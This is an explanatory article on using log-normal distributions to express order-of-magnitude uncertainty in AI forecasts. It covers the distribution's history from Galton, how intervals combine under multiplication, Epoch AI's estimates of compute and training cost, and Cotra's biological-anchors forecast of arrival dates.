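# Log-normal distributions for order-of-magnitude uncertainty in AI forecasts

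## What a log-normal distribution is and where it came from

A log-normal distribution is the probability distribution of a positive quantity whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. It describes uncertainty as multiplying or dividing by some factor, where a normal distribution describes it as adding or subtracting some amount. Economists use it for incomes, and geologists use it for the concentration of metals in rock. AI forecasters use it for quantities they can estimate only roughly, such as the computation used to train a model, the cost of training, or the computation a future system would need. Estimates of these quantities can differ by an order of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of ten, and sometimes by several.

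A normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, represents that much uncertainty poorly. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that training a certain model cost about $10 million, with a 5% chance that it cost less than $1 million and a 5% chance that it cost more than $100 million. A normal distribution that matches those limits has its centre at $50.5 million, five times the best guess, and puts almost 5% of the probability on a negative cost. Keeping the centre at $10 million and widening the curve until its 95th percentile reaches $100 million is worse, because the chance of a negative cost rises to about 43%. Neither curve fits because the forecaster's limits are a tenth of the best guess and ten times the best guess, which makes them symmetric in ratios rather than in differences, as a normal distribution requires.

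### Galton's giants and McAlister's law

In *The Geometric Mean, in Vital and Social Statistics* (1879), the scientist Francis Galton objected to how statisticians applied the normal distribution to all sorts of biological and social measurements. They assumed that an error above the truth is as likely as an equal error below it. Galton agreed that this worked well enough near the average, but it broke down far from the average. If giants of more than twice the mean height exist, then a symmetric distribution implies the possibility of dwarfs "whose stature is less than nothing at all".

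A normal curve allows negative heights, but this does no practical harm when modeling human height. In one sample of 1,052 women, the average was 62.5 inches and the standard deviation was 2.4, so a height of zero is 26 standard deviations below the average, and a normal and a log-normal curve fit the sample about equally well. Allowing negative values starts to matter when the spread is as large as the average, as it often is when estimating the cost of an AI system.

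Galton also based an argument for thinking in ratios on Fechner's law, a rule from the psychology of perception under which the strength of a sensation is proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus. For example, if greys are made by scattering white on a black ground in amounts of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, they look evenly spaced. Someone trying to match the grey with 8 portions of white is therefore as likely to pick the one with 16 as the one with 4, although the first error is 8 portions and the second only 4. If two equally good judges estimate the white at 4 and 16, the best conclusion is the geometric mean, 8 (the square root of 4 × 16), rather than the arithmetic mean, 10. Galton thought the same held for judgments of weight, loudness and length. He also applied it to much of social life, since a large population adds more people than a small one in similar conditions, and capital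 in a business grows in proportion to its size. When he reprinted the argument a decade later in *Natural Inheritance*, he required only that "Weber's or some other geometric law" should hold.

He then gave the mathematics to Donald McAlister, a fellow of St John's College, Cambridge. In *The Principal Averages and the Laws of Error which Lead to Them*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1911) explains McAlister's solution. If the geometric mean of some measurements is the most probable value of a quantity, then the arithmetic mean of their logarithms is the most probable value of its logarithm. Mathematicians already knew that the normal law of error leads to the arithmetic mean, so McAlister supposed that the logarithms obey the normal law and substituted back. On the logarithmic scale, the probability of an error then depends only on the ratio between the measurement and the truth, so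 a measurement of twice the true value is as likely as one of half the true value.

Keynes also showed that McAlister's law is one of a family of laws that all lead to the geometric mean. He thought its main advantage was practical, since it let statisticians reuse expressions already worked out for the normal curve. Anyone using the log-normal today therefore needs more than a good reason to think in ratios, because it is a convenient but separate assumption that the logarithms follow a normal curve.

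McAlister's paper also introduced the terms "higher quartile" and "lower quartile", according to the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (Q)*, so percentiles have been used to describe the width of a log-normal from the start. Neither Galton nor McAlister named the distribution. S. Nydell wrote "logarithmic-normal" in 1919, and J. H. Gaddum proposed "lognormal" in 1945, according to *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (L)*. The same entry cites a claim that the mathematician Seidel had asked and answered Galton's question in 1863.

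The 1879 papers lacked data. In *Life of Francis Galton*, Karl Pearson wrote that McAlister had given no numerical illustration. Pearson knew of no thorough test of the curve against observations and feared that it would fail one. He also described a small experiment in which people guessed the shade midway between a tint that was 1/10 black and one that was 9/10 black. The guesses clustered around 7/10 black, whereas the geometric mean is 3/10. Pearson allowed that people might have been judging the amount of white instead, as Galton had in his own example. That would fit the guesses, because the geometric mean of 9/10 white and 1/10 white is 3/10 white, which is 7/10 black. Whether a quantity behaves geometrically can therefore depend on how it is measured.

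Later data fit the log-normal curve better than Pearson expected. The delay between infection and symptoms follows it closely for many diseases, including chickenpox and salmonella, and so do farm sizes and the number of words in a writer's sentences.

### The definition, and how an interval fixes the curve

Write X for the quantity and ln X for its natural logarithm. If ln X follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then X follows a log-normal distribution, with density

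f(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)), for x > 0.

The exponential is the familiar bell curve, applied to ln x. The x in the denominator is there because equal steps along the logarithmic scale cover longer and longer stretches of the ordinary scale, so the same probability has to spread more thinly as x grows. Three different "typical values" follow:

- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)
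- mode = exp(μ − σ²)

The median has half the probability on each side, the mean is the long-run average, and the mode is where the density peaks. The log standard deviation, σ, sets the width. It is given here in natural-log units, and dividing by 2.303 converts it to orders of magnitude (OOM).

Hardly anyone has direct intuitions about μ and σ. Forecasters more often start from a 90% interval, running from a 5th percentile a to a 95th percentile b, and those two numbers fix the whole distribution. On the logarithmic scale the median sits halfway between the ends, which on the ordinary scale makes it the square root of ab. The 5th and 95th percentiles of any normal distribution lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, 3.29 in all, so

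σ = ln(b/a) / 3.29.

In the earlier training cost example, the range is 1 to 100 in millions of dollars, so the median is √100 = 10. The log standard deviation is 4.605/3.29 = 1.40, or 0.61 OOM. The mean is 10 × exp(0.98), about 27, and the mode is 10 × exp(−1.96), about 1.4. The median, mean and mode are all defensible "best guesses" for the same uncertainty, but the mean is about nineteen times the mode.

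The mean lies far above the median because multiplying a number by some factor adds more than dividing it by the same factor takes away. Suppose you start with 100 and toss a coin four times, doubling the number on heads and halving it on tails. The possible results are 6.25, 25, 100, 400 and 1,600, with chances of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16. In ratios, these results are symmetric around the median of 100. But a rise from 100 to 1,600 adds 1,500, while the equally likely fall to 6.25 takes away less than 94, so the mean is 244. The training-cost estimate works the same way. Costs above $100 million have only a 5% chance but account for about 40% of the mean, while the entire lower half of the distribution accounts for about 8%.

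The gap widens quickly as uncertainty grows. In the table below, "within a factor of k" means a 90% interval from the median divided by k to the median times k.

| Known to within a factor of | σ (natural logs) | σ (OOM) | Mode ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 37% |
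| 10 | 1.40 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1.22 | 0.0004 | 50 | 8% |

The choice between mean and median hardly matters when the uncertainty is a factor of 2, but the median is much safer to quote when it is a factor of 100. The mean is then fifty times the median, and the true value has only an 8% chance of exceeding the mean. The mean also depends heavily on the exact shape of the upper tail, where a forecaster usually has the least evidence.

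### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The log-normal suits estimates that come from multiplication, because logarithms turn products into sums, and a sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. If two independent quantities are log-normal, their product is log-normal too. Its median is the product of the two medians, and the squares of the log standard deviations add:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂².

Division works the same way, except that you divide the medians. The squared sigmas still add, because dividing by an uncertain number creates as much uncertainty as multiplying by it.

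Suppose a forecaster multiplies two independent log-normal quantities, each known to within a factor of 10 with 90% confidence. Each has σ = 1.40, so the product has σ = 1.40 × √2 = 1.98, and its 90% interval runs from the median divided by 26 to the median times 26. An error of a factor of 100 in the product would usually require two large errors in the same direction. The chance that both quantities exceed their 95th percentiles is only 1 in 400, and the chance that the product exceeds 100 times its median by any combination is about 1%. In general, if n independent quantities are each known to within a factor of k, their product is known to within a factor of k^√n. Four quantities known to within a factor of 3 give a product known to within a factor of 9, compared with 81 if the worst cases are multiplied together.

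If one factor is known to within 10× and another to within 2×, their product is known to within about 11×. The wider factor accounts for 92% of the product's squared sigma, so refining the narrower one would barely reduce the total uncertainty. This calculation assumes independent errors, and errors that share a cause can make the product much more uncertain. It also applies only to products, since sums of log-normal quantities have no such simple rule.

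There are two quite separate reasons for expecting the result of a multiplication to be log-normal, and they are easy to run together.

One is the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent terms approaches a normal distribution under mild conditions, whatever the distributions of the individual terms, provided that no single term dominates. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the product of many independent positive factors approaches a log-normal distribution. The result of the coin-tossing game above does so after enough tosses, though each toss has only two outcomes. This is the mathematics behind Galton's remark about capital growing in proportion to its size. *Lognormal Distribution* (Hart, 2018) traces the idea from Galton through the astronomer J. C. Kapteyn, who in 1903 studied how such distributions arise and devised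 a machine to generate one, to Robert Gibrat's 1931 work on economic sizes. Gibrat's "law of proportionate effect" holds that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size, so many years of growth multiply the firm's initial size by many random factors.

The other reason is that the forecaster has assumed log-normal inputs. An estimate of training compute might multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. With only four factors, and often one carrying most of the uncertainty, the central limit theorem barely applies. If the distribution of the dominant input had two humps, say because the developer used either a small cluster or a large one, the distribution of the product would have two humps as well. Most AI estimates are log-normal mainly because the forecaster chose log-normal inputs, not because of the theorem.

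One reason to choose the log-normal is that it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance of the logarithm, which roughly means that it adds the least information beyond those two numbers. But a forecaster who gives only a 5th and a 95th percentile has not specified that variance. Many other distributions have the same two percentiles, and they can differ considerably beyond them.

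### Variation among many things, and belief about one

In the memoir that Galton communicated to the Royal Society, McAlister began by noting that a large set of measurements may all be approximations to the true value of one unknown quantity, or may belong to the different members of a large class. The same formula applies in both cases, but Keynes was careful to distinguish McAlister's law of error from Kapteyn's work on frequency curves, which describe how a population varies.

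Household incomes are an example of variation. There are millions of them, so anyone can plot them and check whether a log-normal fits. Here σ measures the spread of log income in the population. Collecting more data makes the estimate of σ more precise but gives no reason for σ itself to shrink.

The computation used to train one particular model has a single true value, which the developer may know exactly, so there is no population to plot. A log-normal for that number describes what a forecaster believes. Its σ measures how uncertain the forecaster is, and it can fall to nearly zero once the developer publishes the figure. Two forecasters with different information can hold different distributions for the same number without either having made a mistake.

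If a forecaster knows nothing about a new firm except its industry, the distribution of firm sizes in that industry is a sensible distribution for their belief about the new firm's size. Evidence that those sizes are log-normal then also supports a log-normal belief. Without such a reference class, a good fit to incomes or incubation times lends little support to using a log-normal for the compute needs of a system that nobody has built. A single outcome can't settle whether the forecaster's distribution was a good one, since even a sound 90% interval misses one time in ten. To check, we have to collect many forecasts by the same person or method and count how often the true value fell inside the interval.

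## How Epoch AI estimates compute and training cost

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates how much computing capacity the largest AI developers use. The developers seldom publish this, so Epoch infers it from electrical power, cloud bills, chip sales and rental prices, and describes most of these inputs with log-normal distributions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval for nearly every uncertain input and explains the reasoning behind it, so a reader can rework the estimates by hand. The results are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch converts other chips to this unit by comparing their rated 8-bit operations per second.

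### From a cloud bill to a number of chips

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents almost all of its chips from cloud companies. Epoch had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, but The Information had reported that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was rising too fast for either total to represent the annual rate on December 31, 2024, so Epoch fits a curve through the two totals and uses it to estimate the rate on that date. Steady exponential growth would imply a rate of about $4 billion a year. Epoch thinks growth was probably concentrated later in 2025, which lowers its median estimate to $3.58 billion, with a 90% interval of $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion.

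Dividing that rate by the cost of renting one H100 for a year gives the number of chips. Epoch's median price is $1.95 an hour, with an interval of $1.51 to $2.52, and a year has 8,760 hours:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents.

The width takes one more line. The spending interval runs a factor of 1.28 either side of its middle (the square root of 4.47/2.73), and the price interval runs a factor of 1.29. For independent factors the squared widths add on the logarithmic scale, so

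√((ln 1.28)² + (ln 1.29)²) = 0.355, and exp(0.355) = 1.43.

Dividing and multiplying 209,000 by 1.43 gives a range of about 146,000 to 299,000, close to Epoch's published interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Pairing the lowest spending with the highest price, and the highest spending with the lowest price, would have given a wider range of 124,000 to 338,000.

### Inputs that share an error

The two annual spending totals probably share some of their error. Both come from the same outlet, and if its definition of compute spending was too broad for one year, it was probably too broad for the other. Epoch allows about 20% either way on each total and draws them with a correlation of 0.5, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that always move together. If the logarithms of two quantities have correlation ρ, the log standard deviation of their product follows from

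σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂.

For a ratio, the last term changes sign, so a shared error makes the ratio more certain, whereas it makes a product less certain. Growth from 2024 to 2025 is the ratio of the two totals. It would be uncertain by a factor of 1.29 if the errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5 the factor falls to 1.2. The spending rate at the turn of the year behaves more like a product because it is close to the geometric mean of the two totals, so the same correlation raises its uncertainty from a factor of 1.14 to 1.17.

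The correlation hardly matters here. The rental price and the timing of growth within 2025 contribute more uncertainty than the totals do, so ignoring the correlation would narrow the final factor only from about 1.43 to 1.41. Correlation would matter much more in an estimate with many factors that all depend on one doubtful source.

### Where a single log-normal is not enough

OpenAI has disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. That figure could refer to the power drawn by the computing equipment (IT power) or by whole data centers, including their cooling. If it refers to whole data centers, the IT power is 1.9 gigawatts divided by a factor that Epoch puts between 1.1 and 1.7.

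Epoch uses a mixture distribution, a weighted combination of one distribution per hypothesis, because a single log-normal would spread the probability smoothly between the two readings even though one of them is wrong. In 90% of draws, Epoch multiplies OpenAI's figure by a factor with an interval of 0.95 to 1.05. In the other 10%, it divides the figure by the facility factor. Epoch favors the IT reading because the industry usually quotes IT power and because the facility reading implies surprisingly few chips.

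The resulting adjustment has a median of 0.99 and a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.05. The facility reading has 10% of the probability, and half of that, 5%, lies below its median of 1 ÷ √(1.1 × 1.7) = 0.73. Almost none of the IT reading lies that low, so 0.73 is also the 5th percentile of the mixture. This lower limit depends heavily on the 10% weight, which is a judgment. If Epoch had chosen 5%, the limit would have been about 0.92.

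Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 show this effect. The last two columns give the median divided by the 5th percentile and the 95th percentile divided by the median. These two ratios would be equal if the distribution were log-normal.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Factor below the median | Factor above the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.39 | 1.26 |
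| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.842–1.72 million | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 million | 0.606–1.64 million | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.635 million | 0.587–0.787 million | 1.08 | 1.24 |

The middle three estimates are nearly symmetric in ratios. OpenAI's estimate has a longer range on the low side because of the facility reading. Epoch gives a one-in-three chance that a second group of chips at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site was already partly running, which extends the range of that company's estimate upward.

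A log-normal has no upper limit, so it can produce impossible shares above 100%. Epoch models the share of Meta's chips that goes to its AI lab as a log-normal with an interval of 33% to 80%, which it calls rough and "vibe-sy". About 0.7% of draws would exceed 100%, so Epoch cuts the distribution off at 90%. The cut barely changes the result, but a log-normal would be a poor choice for a share with a wider interval or a higher median.

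### The cost of a training run

Before this work on companies, researchers at Epoch and Stanford had built a similar model for individual AI systems. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what it cost to train 41 of them. Their preferred method counts electricity plus the amortized cost of the hardware, meaning only the value that the chips lose while the training runs. They assumed that chips lose value at 0.14 OOM a year, or about 28%, because newer chips offer more performance for the same money. A linear approximation then gives

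hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10.

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, the most of any publicly announced system it examined. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. Because the second figure is 20 times the first, a forecaster comparing cost estimates should check how each one defines cost before considering the uncertainty intervals.

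To estimate the uncertainty, Cottier and colleagues used normal distributions for the depreciation rate and the utilization rate (how much of the chips' peak speed the training achieves), and log-normal distributions for every other input. For systems trained on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, they found a 90% interval from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, which would be $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

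Two inputs nearly account for this range. The price of a GPU is uncertain by a factor of 2, and the number of chip-hours by a factor of 3:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.30, and exp(1.30) = 3.7.

An uncertainty of a factor of 3.7 in either direction gives a range of 0.27 to 3.7 times the estimate, which rounds to the published 0.3 to 4. A complete server costs between 1.3 and 2.1 times as much as its chips, and including that uncertainty raises the factor only to about 3.75. Better data on server prices would therefore hardly narrow the range, but if a developer disclosed its chip-hours, the uncertainty would fall to roughly a factor of 2.

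The growth rate is much more certain than any single cost. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. An error that doubles every estimate doesn't change the growth rate, and errors specific to one system partly average out across the 41 systems. According to Epoch AI's more recent *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but these figures cover whole companies and so include the cost of serving customers.

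#### Compute outside the final run

The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 leaves out experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments. Cottier and colleagues included these for four systems by multiplying the compute of the final run by a log-normal factor with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4, which gives a median of 2.2. They had limited but reasonable evidence for this range. The developers of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, put their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. In the project behind BLOOM, an openly developed language model, smaller models used about 63% of the project's compute, which implies a factor of 2.7. The upper limit of 4 was a guess at what several large experiments might add.

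A log-normal doesn't quite fit this factor, because total compute can't be less than the compute of the final run, yet about 1.6% of draws fall below 1. One fix is to apply the log-normal only to the extra compute, which ranges from 0.2 to 3 times that of the final run. This doesn't change the 5th and 95th percentiles, but it lowers the median factor from 2.2 to about 1.8, so the median can vary a fair amount even when everyone agrees on those percentiles.

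Later evidence suggests higher factors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. This implies a company-wide factor above 2. But some of those experiments were for later models or for models that never appeared, so the factor for a single system is still hard to determine.

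### Sums, and why Epoch simulates

For those same four systems, Cottier and colleagues added up the costs of hardware, energy and research staff. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff estimate is itself a product of uncertain numbers. One is the share of a full-time job that each listed contributor spent on the project, which for most of the systems was somewhere between 5% and 80%.

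Log-normal quantities are harder to add than to multiply, because the logarithm of a sum has no simple form. The sum of two log-normal costs is therefore not log-normal, and its median is generally not the sum of their medians. The total may be close to log-normal, especially when one cost dominates, but no short formula gives its percentiles.

Sums behave differently. In the DeepMind estimate, Epoch adds Nvidia chips equivalent to 1.23 million H100s, uncertain by a factor of 1.29, to Google's own chips, equivalent to 3.73 million H100s and uncertain by a factor of 1.22. The total of 4.98 million is uncertain by a factor of only 1.17, less than either part. An overestimate of one part can offset an underestimate of the other, and each error affects only part of the total. Epoch draws the two parts independently, which it concedes is a simplification. If their errors always moved together,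 the factor would be 1.24.

Monte Carlo simulation handles mixtures, cut-offs, correlations and sums in the same way, without special mathematics. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, applies the formula and records the result. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution, and its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are the published figures. If chip-hours affect both the hardware cost and the electricity bill, the program uses the same draw for both, so the two costs rise and fall together. Simulation can't improve the inputs. When the formula only multiplies independent log-normal factors, as in the last step of the Anthropic estimate, simulation gives the same result as a simple hand calculation.

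### Checks against disclosed figures

Cottier and colleagues found only two systems whose developers had reported both the computing resources and the cost. OPT-175B trained for 793.5 hours at a reported $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million from cloud rental prices, and their amortized estimate was $0.7 million. They had to infer BLOOM's actual cost. If the project's €3 million grant covered everything, and the final run's share of the cost matched its 37% share of the energy, that run cost about $1.2 million, which is between their amortized estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and their cloud estimate of about $2 million.

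Both costs lie within 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimates, but this is very weak evidence of calibration. Sound 90% intervals would contain two independent costs 81% of the time, and badly overconfident intervals that each contained the true cost only half the time would still contain both 25% of the time. The two cases were also unusually easy because the developers had published how much computing they used. The check therefore barely tests estimates of chip-hours, the largest source of uncertainty for a system like GPT-4. With chip-hours known, the remaining uncertainty should be about a factor of 2, but the amortized estimate for OPT-175B missed by a factor of 2.8. Part of that gap may come from different definitions of cost, since an hourly rate for a cluster is closer to a rental price than to depreciation.

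An Amazon disclosure provided a harder test of Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch's AI Chip Sales model estimates how many chips each designer has sold or delivered. In early January 2026, Epoch used it to estimate that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own data centers. On February 5, Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch had started from the roughly one million chips it believed were running at two large sites and scaled up for chips elsewhere. A version of that calculation with explicit intervals gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is at about the 9th percentile, which is unremarkable for one miss. But Epoch presents this version alongside Amazon's number, so it is not a clean test.

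The comparison for Nvidia looks better. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Hopper estimate is not fully independent of Huang's figure, because Epoch had raised its assumed Hopper prices partly in response to his statement.

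The simulation's intervals reflect uncertainty about the inputs but don't account for mistakes in the spreadsheet. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected stale and inconsistent data that had inflated its estimate of the world's AI computing capacity by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Comparing separate methods can expose some of these mistakes. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, a model based on cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate of 1.74 million based on power. For the end of 2024, the two estimates differ more, at 506,000 and 384,000, though their intervals overlap.

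One input to the estimate at the start of this section, Anthropic's 2025 compute spending, can now be checked against the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, public since October 26, 2026. Epoch had put that spending between $5.67 billion and $8.16 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, reports $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025, so the last quarter has to be inferred. It also reports $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. If spending rose every quarter, Anthropic spent between $1.5 billion and $3.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and between $5.8 billion and $7.7 billion in the full year, which is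 within Epoch's range.

That whole range fits inside Epoch's interval, provided the filing's "compute and infrastructure" expense covers roughly the same things as the cloud spending in the press reports. This supports Epoch's spending estimate, mostly by suggesting that the press reports behind it were accurate. A spending total can't test the other main input, the price Anthropic paid per H100-hour, which contributes slightly more than half of the squared uncertainty in the chip count for the end of 2024.

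## From compute requirements to arrival dates

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have put distributions on that amount and then converted them into arrival dates. These distributions are much wider than Epoch AI's in the last section, which were for numbers that somebody already knew.

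### Turning orders of magnitude into years

The conversion compares the compute required with the compute available. Both are in effective FLOP, which count better algorithms as extra compute: if a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, each FLOP counts double. Suppose the largest training run in the starting year uses 10^a effective FLOP, this figure grows by g OOM a year, and the future system needs 10^R. Developers can then afford the system after

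T = (R − a) / g years.

If the required compute is log-normal, R is normal, with mean m and standard deviation s (in OOM). Subtracting a and dividing by g keeps it normal, so T is normal too, with mean (m − a)/g and standard deviation s/g. Although the distribution of required compute has a very long upper tail, the distribution of arrival dates is symmetric, with each OOM of required compute adding 1/g years.

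In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP, assuming that year's algorithms, with a log standard deviation of 3 OOM. The largest training runs of the time used about 10^25 FLOP, 7 OOM below his central estimate.

| Growth (g) | Median date | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 OOM a year | 2030 | 3 years | 2025–2035 |
| 0.5 OOM a year | 2037 | 6 years | 2027–2047 |

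The 90% interval for the compute requirement covers nearly ten OOM, but at the faster rate, affordable compute crosses it in only a decade. These are the dates when the compute becomes affordable. Barnett's median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2045, because he also allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong.

The table treats g as known. Suppose instead g is log-normal with a median of 0.71 OOM a year, known to within a factor of 2. If g were exactly 0.71, the median wait would be 9.9 years, with a 90% interval of 2.9 to 16.9. With g uncertain, the median is 9.5 years and the interval is 2.4 to 24. The early end moves half a year earlier and the late end seven years later, because the wait is the number of remaining OOMs divided by g, and halving g adds more years than doubling it saves. A log-normal on a doubling time, as in the *AI 2027* forecast,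 lengthens the late tail for the same reason.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a recent figure for g, taken from John Crox's comparison with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. The physical compute available for training grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. Together that is 10.7-fold a year after rounding, or 1.03 OOM, so Barnett's distribution would now give a median of about 2030. The data don't cover any acceleration since 2025.

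Algorithmic progress is the less certain term. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a given capability level fell by roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Using those rates in the same sum would give a g of 1.8 to 2.3. However, they include gains from post-training, and the older 3-fold figure covers only pre-training, so the two aren't quite comparable.

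### What Cotra's distribution is made of

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Its forecast of training compute is a mixture of six distributions, each based on a different comparison with biology, plus the possibility that none of them is high enough, though people often remember it as a single log-normal. All the figures are based on 2020 algorithms.

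| Hypothesis | What sets the compute | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
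| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the above | – | 10% |

The six medians, weighted as in the table, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 OOM. Disagreement over which comparison to use therefore contributes more uncertainty than Barnett's whole distribution contains, even ignoring the width of each hypothesis.

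#### Log-uniform horizons

For the three neural-network hypotheses, Cotra multiplied

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Its median is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, which drew on a report by Joe Carlsmith. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

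H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she divided H into three ranges and gave each a log-uniform distribution, which has hard limits and assigns the same probability to each factor of ten between them. The short range runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, and the medium range from there to a million seconds, about 12 days. The long range continues to a billion seconds, or 32 years, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. Within the neural-network family, the short range gets 31% of the weight, the medium 46% and the long 23%, so the distribution of H has three flat steps instead of a log-normal's smooth hump. Multiplying by the other uncertain factors smooths the steps, which is probably why the finished curves look so much like log-normals.

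#### Skewed multipliers

The lifetime and evolution hypotheses start from an estimate of total computation. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a factor with a median of 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second, a rate based on the number of nematode worms, and used the resulting 10^41 FLOP as the median without adjusting it.

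Both multipliers are skew-log-normal with a standard deviation of about 5 OOM. The logarithm follows a bell curve with one tail stretched, whose density is

(2/ω) × φ(z) × Φ(λz), where z = (y − ξ)/ω.

Here y is the logarithm, ξ and ω set the position and width, φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and λ sets the skew. If λ is 0, the distribution is an ordinary log-normal. Cotra skewed the lifetime multiplier upward because a system might need far more compute than a child's brain. She skewed the evolution multiplier downward because engineers might do much better than natural selection. An ordinary log-normal with this standard deviation has a 90% interval that extends 8.2 OOM on either side of the median. With the greatest upward skew the formula allows, the interval would run from about 5 OOM below the median to 11 OOM above.

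#### Truncation at compute already tried

These wide distributions put some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10^23 FLOP to train and did not transform the economy. Cotra set the probability below that level to zero. She also reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, a range companies could have afforded to try, with smaller reductions at higher levels of compute. She then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

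The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis and under 5% from the others. When a hypothesis loses probability this way, the loss is evidence against it, so its weight should fall as well. Cotra described the loss as almost a factor of 2 against the lifetime hypothesis, although losing 30% is closer to a factor of 1.4. She gave the hypothesis a weight of 5%, also citing how many more examples AI systems need than people do.

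#### Weight on "none of these"

A log-normal puts all its probability at finite values, so enough growth in compute will eventually pass any percentile below the 100th. Cotra reserved 10% for the chance that even the compute of evolution would not be enough with 2020 algorithms. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. The 10% is not assigned to any amount of compute, so her compute distribution has a median but no 95th percentile. In her forecast, it counts as no transformative AI this century.

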